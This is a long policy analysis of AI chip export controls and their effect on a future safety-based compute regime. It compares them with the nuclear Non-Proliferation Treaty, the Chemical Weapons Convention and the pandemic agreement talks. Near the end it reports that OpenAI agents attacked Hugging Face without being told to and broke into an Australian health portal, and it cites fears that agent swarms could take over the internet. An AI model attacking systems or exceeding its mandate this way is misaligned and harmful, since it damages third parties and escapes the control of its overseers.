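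Brazil and Egypt are among the states that have refused further restrictions. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled them out until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the treaty. Brazil also has secrets to protect in its uranium enrichment and naval reactor programmes, so unfairness is probably not its only reason. Tannenwald describes a similar case at a review conference, where non-aligned states did not agree to the stronger inspections that the nuclear powers wanted, which would have applied mostly to non-nuclear members.

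Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold review conferences every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They last succeeded in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), and failed in 2015, 2022 and 2026.

The 2026 conference ran for four weeks in New York, ending on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four versions of the document but never submitted the last one for adoption. Diplomats had removed several passages on disarmament from the first draft, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely.

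The final dispute was over Iran. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to reach consensus to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. The American delegate blamed Iran, calling it "a prolific Treaty violator". Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed countries, the United States and Israel, had attacked Iran.

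Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes Viet calling the third failure in a row "disastrous". The treaty's obligations still apply, though. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) found that governments strongly supported the treaty in words but did too little to keep their promises.

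Failed conferences are only a rough measure of resentment. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement over passages about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, a dispute that had little to do with inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The clearest protest against that inequality is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every country that joins. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt it, the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. It took effect in 2021. More than 70 countries have joined, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and South Africa, but no country with nuclear weapons has. Its supporters have stayed in the NPT, so they have used the new treaty to press the nuclear powers while still benefiting from their neighbours' restraint.

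### A ban that applies to everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all 193 members. Each gave up the right to have chemical weapons and is subject to the same inspection system. The convention required members that had such weapons to destroy them under supervision. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

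The Chemical Weapons Convention's equal rules removed the complaint that some members may keep weapons that others may not have. But not every member complied. International investigators found that Syrian forces used chemical weapons again after Syria joined in 2013. Developing countries also continued to object to the Australia Group's separate export controls.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not prove that powerful states will accept the same bans they ask of others. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had large nuclear and conventional forces and little military need for chemical weapons. Giving them up was much easier than it would be to give up nuclear weapons, or the computing power on which their companies and armed forces now rely.

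### What carries over to AI chips

The NPT's history makes it plausible that governments could follow American chip rules for years while disliking them. Miller's findings on dependence fit Malaysia and Singapore particularly well, because both need American chips and trade. However, the treaty's members had more reasons to comply than most third countries have under chip controls.

Non-nuclear states negotiated and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they can leave it on three months' notice. The US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the chip rules alone and can change them without other countries' consent. If a Brazilian government wanted to stop following the chip rules, it would have no treaty to withdraw from and would still need a licence to buy the chips.

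Chip restrictions also differ from nonproliferation rules in how much security they give the countries that comply. When Argentina and Brazil gave up the option of a bomb, each became safer from the other, but Thailand becomes no safer when a data centre in Malaysia cannot get H100s. Japan or India may benefit from limits on China's military computing, but the countries that need licences, such as Brazil and Indonesia, have much less to gain.

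The NPT also recognised a right to peaceful technology, though members dispute how well suppliers have honoured it. BIS has not promised the five newly licensed countries any minimum number of chips for hospitals, universities or local companies.

A nuclear bomb has no ordinary commercial use, so a country can give it up and still build reactors. Developers use the same AI chips for weapons research, weather forecasts and customer service. The Hudson Institute argues that preventing catastrophe outweighs fairness, but this argument is harder to apply to chips because most of those that BIS refused to license would probably have gone to harmless work.

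The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has hardly changed in decades, so inspectors can keep looking for the same thing. But AI developers need much more compute every year, so a fixed limit on chips soon becomes outdated. Buyers also need a new approval for each generation of chips, which renews Washington's influence over them and gives them new reasons to complain.

The most important difference between the nuclear and chip cases may be whether the great powers agree on the restrictions. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies who both wanted fewer nuclear states, whereas Washington and Beijing disagree about who should have advanced chips. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition among suppliers makes nuclear technology easier to get unless powerful states suppress that competition. Huawei still sells too few AI chips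 abroad to give most countries a real alternative. If it could supply many more, the United States would have to enforce its rules while a rival seller had a strong incentive to help buyers avoid them.

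## Whether denial now would weaken a safety regime later

Most countries accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it also restrained their neighbours. A safety-based compute regime, which would limit or monitor large-scale computing power because of the dangers of advanced AI, could offer a similar benefit, since one country's AI disaster might harm many others. But by then governments would have spent years watching Washington use limits on compute to hold China back and reward its own partners. According to the erosion argument, this history would make the regime harder to run. The argument has three premises:

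1. A safety regime would need third countries to host inspections, police customs and turn away companies trying to evade the limits.
2. How much they helped would depend partly on whether they considered the regime legitimate.
3. When a powerful state denies others chips for its own advantage, governments come to see all compute limits as less legitimate, including those meant for safety.

### Who makes the argument

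Published versions of this argument tend to contain only part of it. ORF America, the Washington affiliate of an Indian think tank, wrote that the tiered American rules had begun to fuel "fear and distrust" and would work against common safety standards for AI. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) comes closest to the third premise. It argues that institutions in rich countries decide what counts as "safety", and that the Global South experiences the resulting limits as "enforced technological underdevelopment". It also criticizes compute thresholds in general, because they can keep local developers out whatever the regulator's motive.

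The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that states can govern AI through the chips it runs on. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that governments have so far used this approach to deny AI capabilities to America's adversaries. An official in Jakarta who knows only that history could easily mistake a safety limit for another export control.

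On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called alesziegler applies similar reasoning to China. He wants Washington to ease its chip controls because the two countries would need to trust each other before they could pause AI development together.

Belfield (2025) takes nearly the opposite view in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He sees the export controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime that governments could turn into a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would not sell large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. His plan relies mainly on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which make the chips or the equipment for them. All four were in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, so they have the least reason to resent American policy.

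### What a few suppliers could enforce alone

The number of countries a regime needs depends on how low it sets its limits. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The table uses these figures to estimate how many H100s a developer would need to reach three possible limits in 100 days.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed | A site outside the US and China that could reach it |
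|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations, where EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk | 2,900 | Mexico's planned Coatlicue, in about 20 days if it uses H100s |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | A G42 cluster with all the chips licensed in November 2025 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | Stargate UAE, once its first gigawatt is complete |

With a limit of 10²⁷, the regime would mostly concern the United States, China and a few others. The United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute, which they could inspect without anyone else's permission. Suppliers could also refuse to sell large clusters elsewhere, and chips already installed there would soon be too old to compete. At 10²⁵, many more governments would matter. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a regime meant to prevent the same dangers would have to lower its limits over time.

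Suppliers can miss a lot of smuggling. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China would be enough for more than twenty training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls can work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls do not themselves give officials these abilities. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that when countries act alone, evaders use the gaps between jurisdictions.

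Plans for a worldwide system have the same problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international council to set the rules for chip exports, but national agencies would still license sales and enforce the rules.

Better hardware could replace some of this help. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security features in exported AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says these could include regular location checks. If a server sold to Thailand were moved to Shenzhen, the seller would know without asking Thai customs. But the checks would not show what model the server was training, and someone might still have to enter the building to check for tampering. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that getting countries to adopt such hardware is a bigger obstacle than engineering it.

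The first premise is therefore strongest for low limits and for finding and refusing evaders. The premise would be wrong if suppliers could account for nearly all the advanced chips in countries whose governments refused to help.

### Obeying a rule and helping to enforce it

The second premise should distinguish obeying a safety regime from actively helping it. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had reasons besides fairness to obey it, and in late 2026 the five newly licensed countries cooperated mostly to protect their supply of chips. A safety regime could probably get basic compliance by selling chips only to countries that followed its rules.

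Diligent enforcement would be harder to secure with incentives. A supplier can see whether a government has passed a customs law, but not whether officers open suspicious crates or investigate a well-connected importer. *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) notes that international organisations can rarely force states to comply and must try to win their voluntary cooperation. Incentives are one way to do that, but a government that enforces the rules only for the reward has little reason to look for violations that nobody else would notice.

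The nuclear record fits this distinction, since Brazil obeys the treaty but refuses the Additional Protocol. If governments that reject a rule's legitimacy found and reported as many violations as those that accept it, given similar resources and rewards, that would be evidence against the premise.

### Does distrust spread?

The best evidence that trust in one institution affects trust in another comes from *The social legitimacy of international organisations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2014), which used two large international surveys to compare three explanations for people's confidence in the UN. The results supported two: how well the UN performed, and "confidence extrapolation", in which people judge a distant body partly by their confidence in institutions they know better.

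This makes spillover plausible, but the third premise requires distrust of BIS, an American agency, to extend to an international body that does not yet exist. People who trust their own parliament may also trust the UN simply because they are trusting people. Surveys of citizens are also weak evidence about ministers and diplomats, who can distinguish BIS from a treaty organisation.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide some evidence against a general loss of faith in AI rules. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international rules. Respondents in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules, although the Diffusion Rule had put all three in its middle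 tier. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

The preference for international over national rules was modest, about a quarter of the 12-percentage-point gap between safety and innovation across all seven countries. Brazilians and South Africans put less weight on safety than Britons or Germans did, and Indians less still. The experiment didn't mention chips, and most respondents had probably never heard of the Diffusion Rule. A direct test would tell half the respondents about American chip licences and then ask everyone whether they would support a safety limit.

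A new body can also earn its own legitimacy. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries in which people's views of an international organisation responded both to how it made decisions and to what it achieved. If that also holds for governments, a compute regime in which Indonesia had a vote could overcome much of the suspicion that BIS had created, though this would be harder if Washington ran the regime.

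UN votes support the same conclusion. Many countries that supported China's complaint about technology controls in 2024 also voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI in 2026. They distrusted one kind of restriction without rejecting international work on AI. But the panel cannot restrict anyone, so voting for it was easy. The third premise would be hard to defend if the governments most opposed to American chip controls readily accepted binding compute limits set by a body they had helped design.

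### Covid vaccines and the pandemic agreement

The talks on a pandemic agreement are one case in which governments that had been denied vaccines were later asked to cooperate on safety. In 2021 rich countries vaccinated around 75% of their people and low-income countries about 2%, according to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*. Drug companies had promised fair distribution but served rich customers first. The review *Competing Theories on Global and Regional Vaccine Inequities* found that scholars most often described the result as "vaccine nationalism" or "vaccine apartheid". The second term recalls the old complaint of "nuclear apartheid".

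In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty to prevent a repetition. For *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations*, Cranston (2025) watched more than fifteen hours of the talks held between November 2023 and March 2024. Developing countries referred 58 times to the article on sharing germs and the resulting benefits, 53 times to the one on transferring technology, and only nine times to the one on prevention and surveillance. Eswatini's delegate said the pandemic had exposed a "lack of transparency and trust".

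The main dispute was over an exchange in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs, and the companies that used them would provide some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. WHO's members adopted the pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the details of this exchange to an annex. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

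Developing countries no longer wanted to rely on promises. At the talks in September 2026, nearly every regional group called for binding contracts with drug companies (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). At the next round in November, Algeria said on behalf of the Africa Group that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those supplying the material (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Rich countries wanted to let users obtain genetic sequences anonymously (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). Anonymity would make it difficult to establish which company owed vaccines.

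By 13 November 2026 negotiators had met nine times without finishing. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they claimed "significant progress" and planned three more rounds before a deadline of May 2027. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described the September round as calm, and several delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake.

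Denial during Covid appears to have weakened a later safety regime, since the memory of it made the agreement slower and harder to negotiate, but it was not the only cause. Developing countries had fought over the same exchange long before 2020, and rich countries also held up the annex by resisting stronger obligations. Every side had national interests at stake. India demanded fair access and technology transfer, but its large drug industry would benefit, and it had curbed its own vaccine exports in 2021. Slow talks are common in any case, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about twelve years to negotiate.

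The developing countries also did not extend their distrust to WHO itself. They wanted WHO or the UN to control the money for pandemic preparedness, and the Africa Group proposed that companies sign their contracts with WHO. They wanted an international body strong enough to make rich countries and companies keep their promises. This is evidence against the third premise in its broadest form. It suggests that resentful governments would still join talks on a compute regime, but would demand guarantees of access to chips that they could enforce.

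The parallel is limited because developing countries have samples that drug companies need, but few have anything as valuable to offer a compute regime. People also died for lack of vaccines, whereas most African and Latin American AI projects have run short of money or electricity before export controls affected them. Resentment about chips may therefore be weaker than about vaccines. The case would also be weaker evidence that denial erodes later cooperation if members agreed on the annex by May 2027 on terms close to those that rich countries had offered all along.

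### Controls as groundwork

A safety regime would need records of where chips are, laws that let officials stop shipments, and companies that are used to checking their customers. The American controls are already producing some of these, such as Malaysia's export permit and the customer records that BIS expects chip sellers to keep. Without American pressure, few governments would have built such systems for a safety regime that might never exist.

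CoCom, the Western export-control group of the Cold War, is a helpful precedent. After it closed, its members used their existing control lists and licensing offices to set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Russia, once CoCom's main target, was a founding member. A new regime can therefore use the tools that once denied technology to a state and still admit that state, although Wassenaar was much weaker than CoCom.

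However, the American systems collect information for a different purpose. BIS wants to know whether a customer is Chinese, while a safety inspector would want to know what anyone is training, including American companies. The records also go to American sellers and agencies rather than to an international body. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes even the lighter rules for small chip purchases as a way to draw the world's demand for computing power into a "U.S. regulatory network". A Chinese university has reasons to say this, but governments elsewhere may share the suspicion. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* treats monitoring features in chips as an extension of export controls, so these features could arouse distrust even if they also served safety.

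If Malaysia or Indonesia dropped its new checks as soon as Washington stopped asking for them, the controls would have left no practices that a safety regime could use. This argument would look stronger if both countries kept the checks and shared the records with other governments.

### Objections that end when access is offered

Governments may also be complaining about denial mainly to get better terms. India, for example, went from criticising the supplier regimes to joining three of them. A safety regime that offered chips could quickly win over such governments despite their past complaints.

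Indonesia's dispute over bird flu is the best example, and it also shows the harm denial can do in the meantime. According to Cranston, Indonesia gave virus samples to WHO laboratories during outbreaks that began in 2005, and manufacturers obtained them without its knowledge or consent. Indonesia was the worst-affected country, but it couldn't get vaccines in time because manufacturers had already committed their supply to others. It then stopped sharing samples, which made it harder for scientists everywhere to track a dangerous virus.

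In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework that linked the sharing of flu viruses to vaccine access. It settled much of the dispute, but only after several years of damage to a safety system. Manufacturers that receive the viruses through WHO's network promise benefits in return, which can include a share of their vaccine production during a pandemic. *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* presents the framework as a model for fair access.

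Such a bargain works only if the government believes the promise. It should agree to help when:

chance that the promise is kept × value of the promised access ≥ cost of helping

Suppose a government values guaranteed chips at 50 and the burden of hosting inspectors and policing customs at 30. It should accept if it thinks it has at least a 60% chance of getting the chips. If earlier dealings with Washington have lowered its estimate to 40%, the promised chips would have to be worth at least 75. Singapore has some reason to make a low estimate, because it faced a new licence requirement just after signing the San Francisco Declaration.

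Denial can therefore make a later regime harder to set up even if no government cares about legitimacy. This is probably the most defensible version of the erosion argument, because it assumes only that governments doubt American promises, not that they distrust compute limits in general. The regime's designers can also address that doubt by making the promise harder to break.

Brazil already enriches its own uranium and still refuses stronger nuclear inspections, which is a reason to doubt that access to a technology ends every objection to inspection. If governments that had all the chips they wanted also refused inspections as unfair, bargaining for access could not fully explain the refusals.

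### After an AI disaster

A serious AI accident could make past refusals to supply chips seem unimportant. If an AI system shut down a neighbour's hospitals, a government might not care who was refused H100s in 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of safety rules. They compare AI with nuclear energy, where public opinion has shifted sharply after major events.

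Governments have moved fast after such shocks. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September states had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Neither limited anyone's reactors, so they required much less of governments than a compute regime would. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, most countries accepted stricter inspections, but some with old complaints about inequality did not.

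Covid started the pandemic talks, but it also gave developing countries a new grievance to bring to them. An AI disaster could have the same effect. Fear would bring governments into negotiations, but many would arrive angry if rich countries had kept the best defensive systems for themselves during the emergency. The argument that a major accident would allow a fresh start would fail if governments then divided over safety limits much as they had over chip controls.

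## What a safety-based regime could offer third countries

A government that doubts American promises will judge a compute regime by what triggers a limit, who sets it, what members get in return, and who inspects. The best-known proposals come from American and British researchers and differ a good deal in what they would offer countries like Kenya or Brazil, which have no companies at the AI frontier.

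### What triggers a limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide ban on training any model with more than an agreed amount of compute. The ban would apply to developers of every nationality.

In 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, drafted a similar agreement with much stricter limits. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. The second rule would apply to the University of Tarapacá in Chile, which plans to buy 96 chips.

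The MIRI team thinks the ban might have to last decades. It accepts that the United States would give up its lead and that the world would go without some useful AI. Chile has no lead to give up, but it would lose the option of building a frontier model while the ban lasted.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes regulating models by what they can do. If tests showed that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe, each country would set its own rules for it. Governments would look for likely frontier developers among the companies that use the most cloud computing, so most users in Africa and Latin America would notice little difference.

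A safety-based regime could still restrict access by nationality if it gave access only to member countries. O'Keefe would use export controls to keep chips and large amounts of cloud computing from countries that don't join. That is easier to defend than BIS's tiers because most countries could join by accepting the rules, but a government that objected to them would still lose access.

### The Brazilian data centre under a uniform limit

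Under the November 2026 rule, a Brazilian or German company would need an American licence to install 10,000 H100s in Brazil, while an American company would not. A uniform limit on training would treat all three alike. The table shows how soon any of them could reach various limits by using all 10,000 chips for one training run at 40% of their top speed.

| Limit on one training run | Time needed with 10,000 H100s | Effect on all three owners |
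|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | They could run existing models but not train a large one |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | They could train a fairly large model |
| 10²⁶ operations | 293 days | The limit would affect only an unusually long run |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | The limit would have no practical effect |

A safety-based regime would probably require each owner of AI chips to declare them and let inspectors check what the chips were being used to train. A Brazilian company would lose some privacy, but it would no longer have to guess whether the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would approve its purchase. Its American competitor would no longer be exempt from the rules. A Chinese customer renting the chips would face the same limit on training as a Brazilian university.

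All this assumes that the uniform limit replaces the American licence. If the United States kept both, the Brazilian company would need BIS's permission to buy the chips and would also have to admit inspectors. Its government would have little reason to see the new regime as fairer than the old one.

### What equal limits leave unequal

A company with a million H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours. In a year it could train about 1,250 models just under that limit, while the Brazilian data centre could train about 12. The company could therefore try far more ideas and serve far more customers with the models that worked.

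MIRI's draft would also let companies keep what they had already built, since it would stop new large training runs but let people go on using current AI systems. A developer that had trained a powerful model a month before the halt could keep selling it, and nobody else could train a rival. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar line when it recognised as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967.

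The type of limit also matters to countries that are behind. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure and a follower's scores 50. If a speed limit lets each improve by 20% a year, they reach 120 and 60 after one year, and the follower never catches up. With a fixed ceiling of 120, the leader has to stop after a year, and the follower can reach 120 in about five years at the same pace if it has the chips. A ceiling is therefore better for latecomers than a speed limit, though few countries have enough computing power to benefit.

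A regime could reduce the remaining inequality by requiring the leaders to withdraw models above the ceiling, as the Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their stockpiles. Companies would strongly oppose this. Letting other countries use the models on guaranteed terms would be easier.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

O'Keefe doubts that governments would trust any international body to regulate their AI industries directly. He wants members to negotiate common standards and put them into national law. The United States and its allies would lead at first, but he expects the allies to want procedures that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Countries that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips. He does not describe how a country could appeal, which is a serious omission for a government whose country BIS has already called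 a diversion risk without publishing the evidence.

In Belfield's plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Indonesia would know what it had to do to get chips, which it does not under BIS's case-by-case review. But it would have to pass a law regulating an industry it does not have. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models jointly in one large project, which would still leave Indonesia with no part in building the most powerful systems.

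In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an AI agency resembling the IAEA. The IAEA's board shows how such an agency could give countries outside the AI frontier a vote. The outgoing board chooses 13 of the 35 members for their advanced nuclear technology, and must include the most advanced country in each region. All the agency's member states elect the other 22. Brazil and South Africa regularly sit on the board, although neither has nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same rules would probably give both countries seats.

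O'Keefe's other model, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), is less encouraging. About 40 members write its standards against money laundering, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. The FATF can put a country on a public list for weak controls, which can make it harder for the country's banks to do business abroad. An AI body built this way could work well and still draw the complaint that a few countries write rules for everyone else.

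### What members get in return

O'Keefe would require the countries that gain most from AI to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. He wants the recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and thinks they should help shape the whole agreement from the start. Recipients could choose, for example, cheaper access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training, or cash.

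He also warns that a country could take chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He therefore wants benefits that are useful to the recipient but do not reward it for leaving. These aims conflict because a recipient can't rely on a benefit that the supplier can switch off.

| Benefit | Can the supplier take it back? | Main drawback for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, but it can refuse the next generation | They need electricity, money and skilled staff |
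| Reserved cloud time | Yes, at once | The data may be stored abroad |
| Cheap use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | The company that owns the model controls it |
| A copy of the model's weights | No | Running the model requires chips |
| Cash | Not once it is paid | Donors may stop paying |

Brazil, which has a site and a budget for a supercomputer, would probably want a guaranteed supply of chips. Kenya might benefit more from money for power stations, since electricity was a problem there before chips were. Both would want a promise that did not depend on who was US president.

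Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI agency could similarly hold a reserve of cloud computing in several countries and release it under published rules. This reserve would cost more to maintain than a store of uranium because the agency would have to keep replacing the chips. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit-sharing has fallen short of its promises, and that international arms control has often lacked money.

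### Who inspects

O'Keefe proposes that the agency's own experts carry out inspections and that members review one another. He also expects powerful members to use their intelligence services and law enforcement, including abroad. For Malaysia, that would look much like the present system, in which American agencies investigate and Malaysian officials try to find out what those agencies know.

Under a uniform limit, inspectors would at least visit the leading countries too. This would avoid a long-standing complaint about nuclear inspections, which are compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons. If the inspection agency chose sites by size, most inspections would take place in the United States and China. Its teams in Virginia or Shanghai could include Brazilian and Indonesian experts.

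Inspectors would need to see more than the chips. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a columnist in The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. He compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. To tell the two kinds of computing apart, inspectors might have to examine a company's records or install monitoring equipment. A Brazilian company might fear that the inspectors would pass its secrets to an American competitor. Argentina and Brazil already inspect each other's nuclear sites, so neighbours could perhaps do some of these inspections too.

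### The calls of 2026 to slow down

These designs became more topical on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

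Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within two days. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax".

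The plan gives most third countries no obvious role. Its second step is for frontier companies in democracies, and India and Brazil, though democracies, have no such companies. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted any global slowdown to protect "the lead of the US and its allies". He supported tighter limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

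In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. He still rejected a complete pause and wanted Washington to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by then.

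### How third countries reacted

The BRICS leaders met in New Delhi the same weekend that Amodei published his first essay. They stressed AI's "immense opportunity" for growth and called for international cooperation to make it more accessible while keeping it safe. Their priorities were clearly different from Amodei's, though they were not replying to him. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, did reply, and supported Amodei's call for outside checks and government oversight of AI companies.

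Ramaphosa's response suggests that a government can want both more AI and stricter supervision of the companies that make it. So does an earlier speech by Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, the president of Somalia, which has no frontier AI companies that regulation could slow down. In September 2025 he asked the Security Council for both international regulation of AI and fair access to it, according to allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate*.

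The Indian press was more suspicious of who would set the pace. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asked whether other countries could have a say if Washington and Beijing decided the pace between them. The New Indian Express columnist noticed that Amodei was asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China.

China, a competitor rather than a third country, made the plainest charge that a slowdown would freeze the existing order. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accused the American companies of trying to keep their market dominance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the same newspaper's complaint about Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". No third-country government is known to have made this accusation officially.

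Some Americans had similar doubts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supported regulation but objected to giving the leading company so much influence over it, especially while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greater danger was inequality in AI, including between powerful states and the rest. His company's business depends on developers sharing models freely.

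A slowdown could deprive poorer countries of real benefits. At the New Delhi summit in February, Amodei said that AI's benefits might be greater in the Global South than anywhere else, and wondered whether it could bring India growth of 20% or 25% a year, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026). He admitted that such figures sounded absurd. If he is even partly right, delay would be expensive for India. But a limit on training new frontier models would not stop an Indian hospital from using existing ones, which may provide many of the early gains.

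### The US-China dialogue

The only talks between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have much more modest aims than a limit on compute. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China said the next round would be in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

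On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

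Xi publicly asked for more coordination on safety, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still undecided. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chips remained in dispute and that the two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

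Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for the US-China channel to work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health portals. Under Triolo's version, the US and China would not have to tell each other about that case, and Australia would not be part of the channel.

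Third countries are not part of this dialogue. They are represented at the UN, where Washington opposes binding rules, and some, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, belong to the G20. Even in the G20, participation can depend on the host. Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. Britain leads the G20 in 2027 and plans to put AI at the centre of its presidency, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

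### Should the two powers agree first?

A limit that left out the United States and China would not cover most of the world's AI compute. Neither country is likely to slow down if it thinks the other will use the time to overtake it, and promises from countries such as Brazil or Kenya can't remove that fear. Two governments can also agree faster than 190 can. If dangerous systems are as close as Amodei thinks, a treaty that took twelve years to negotiate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, would come much too late.

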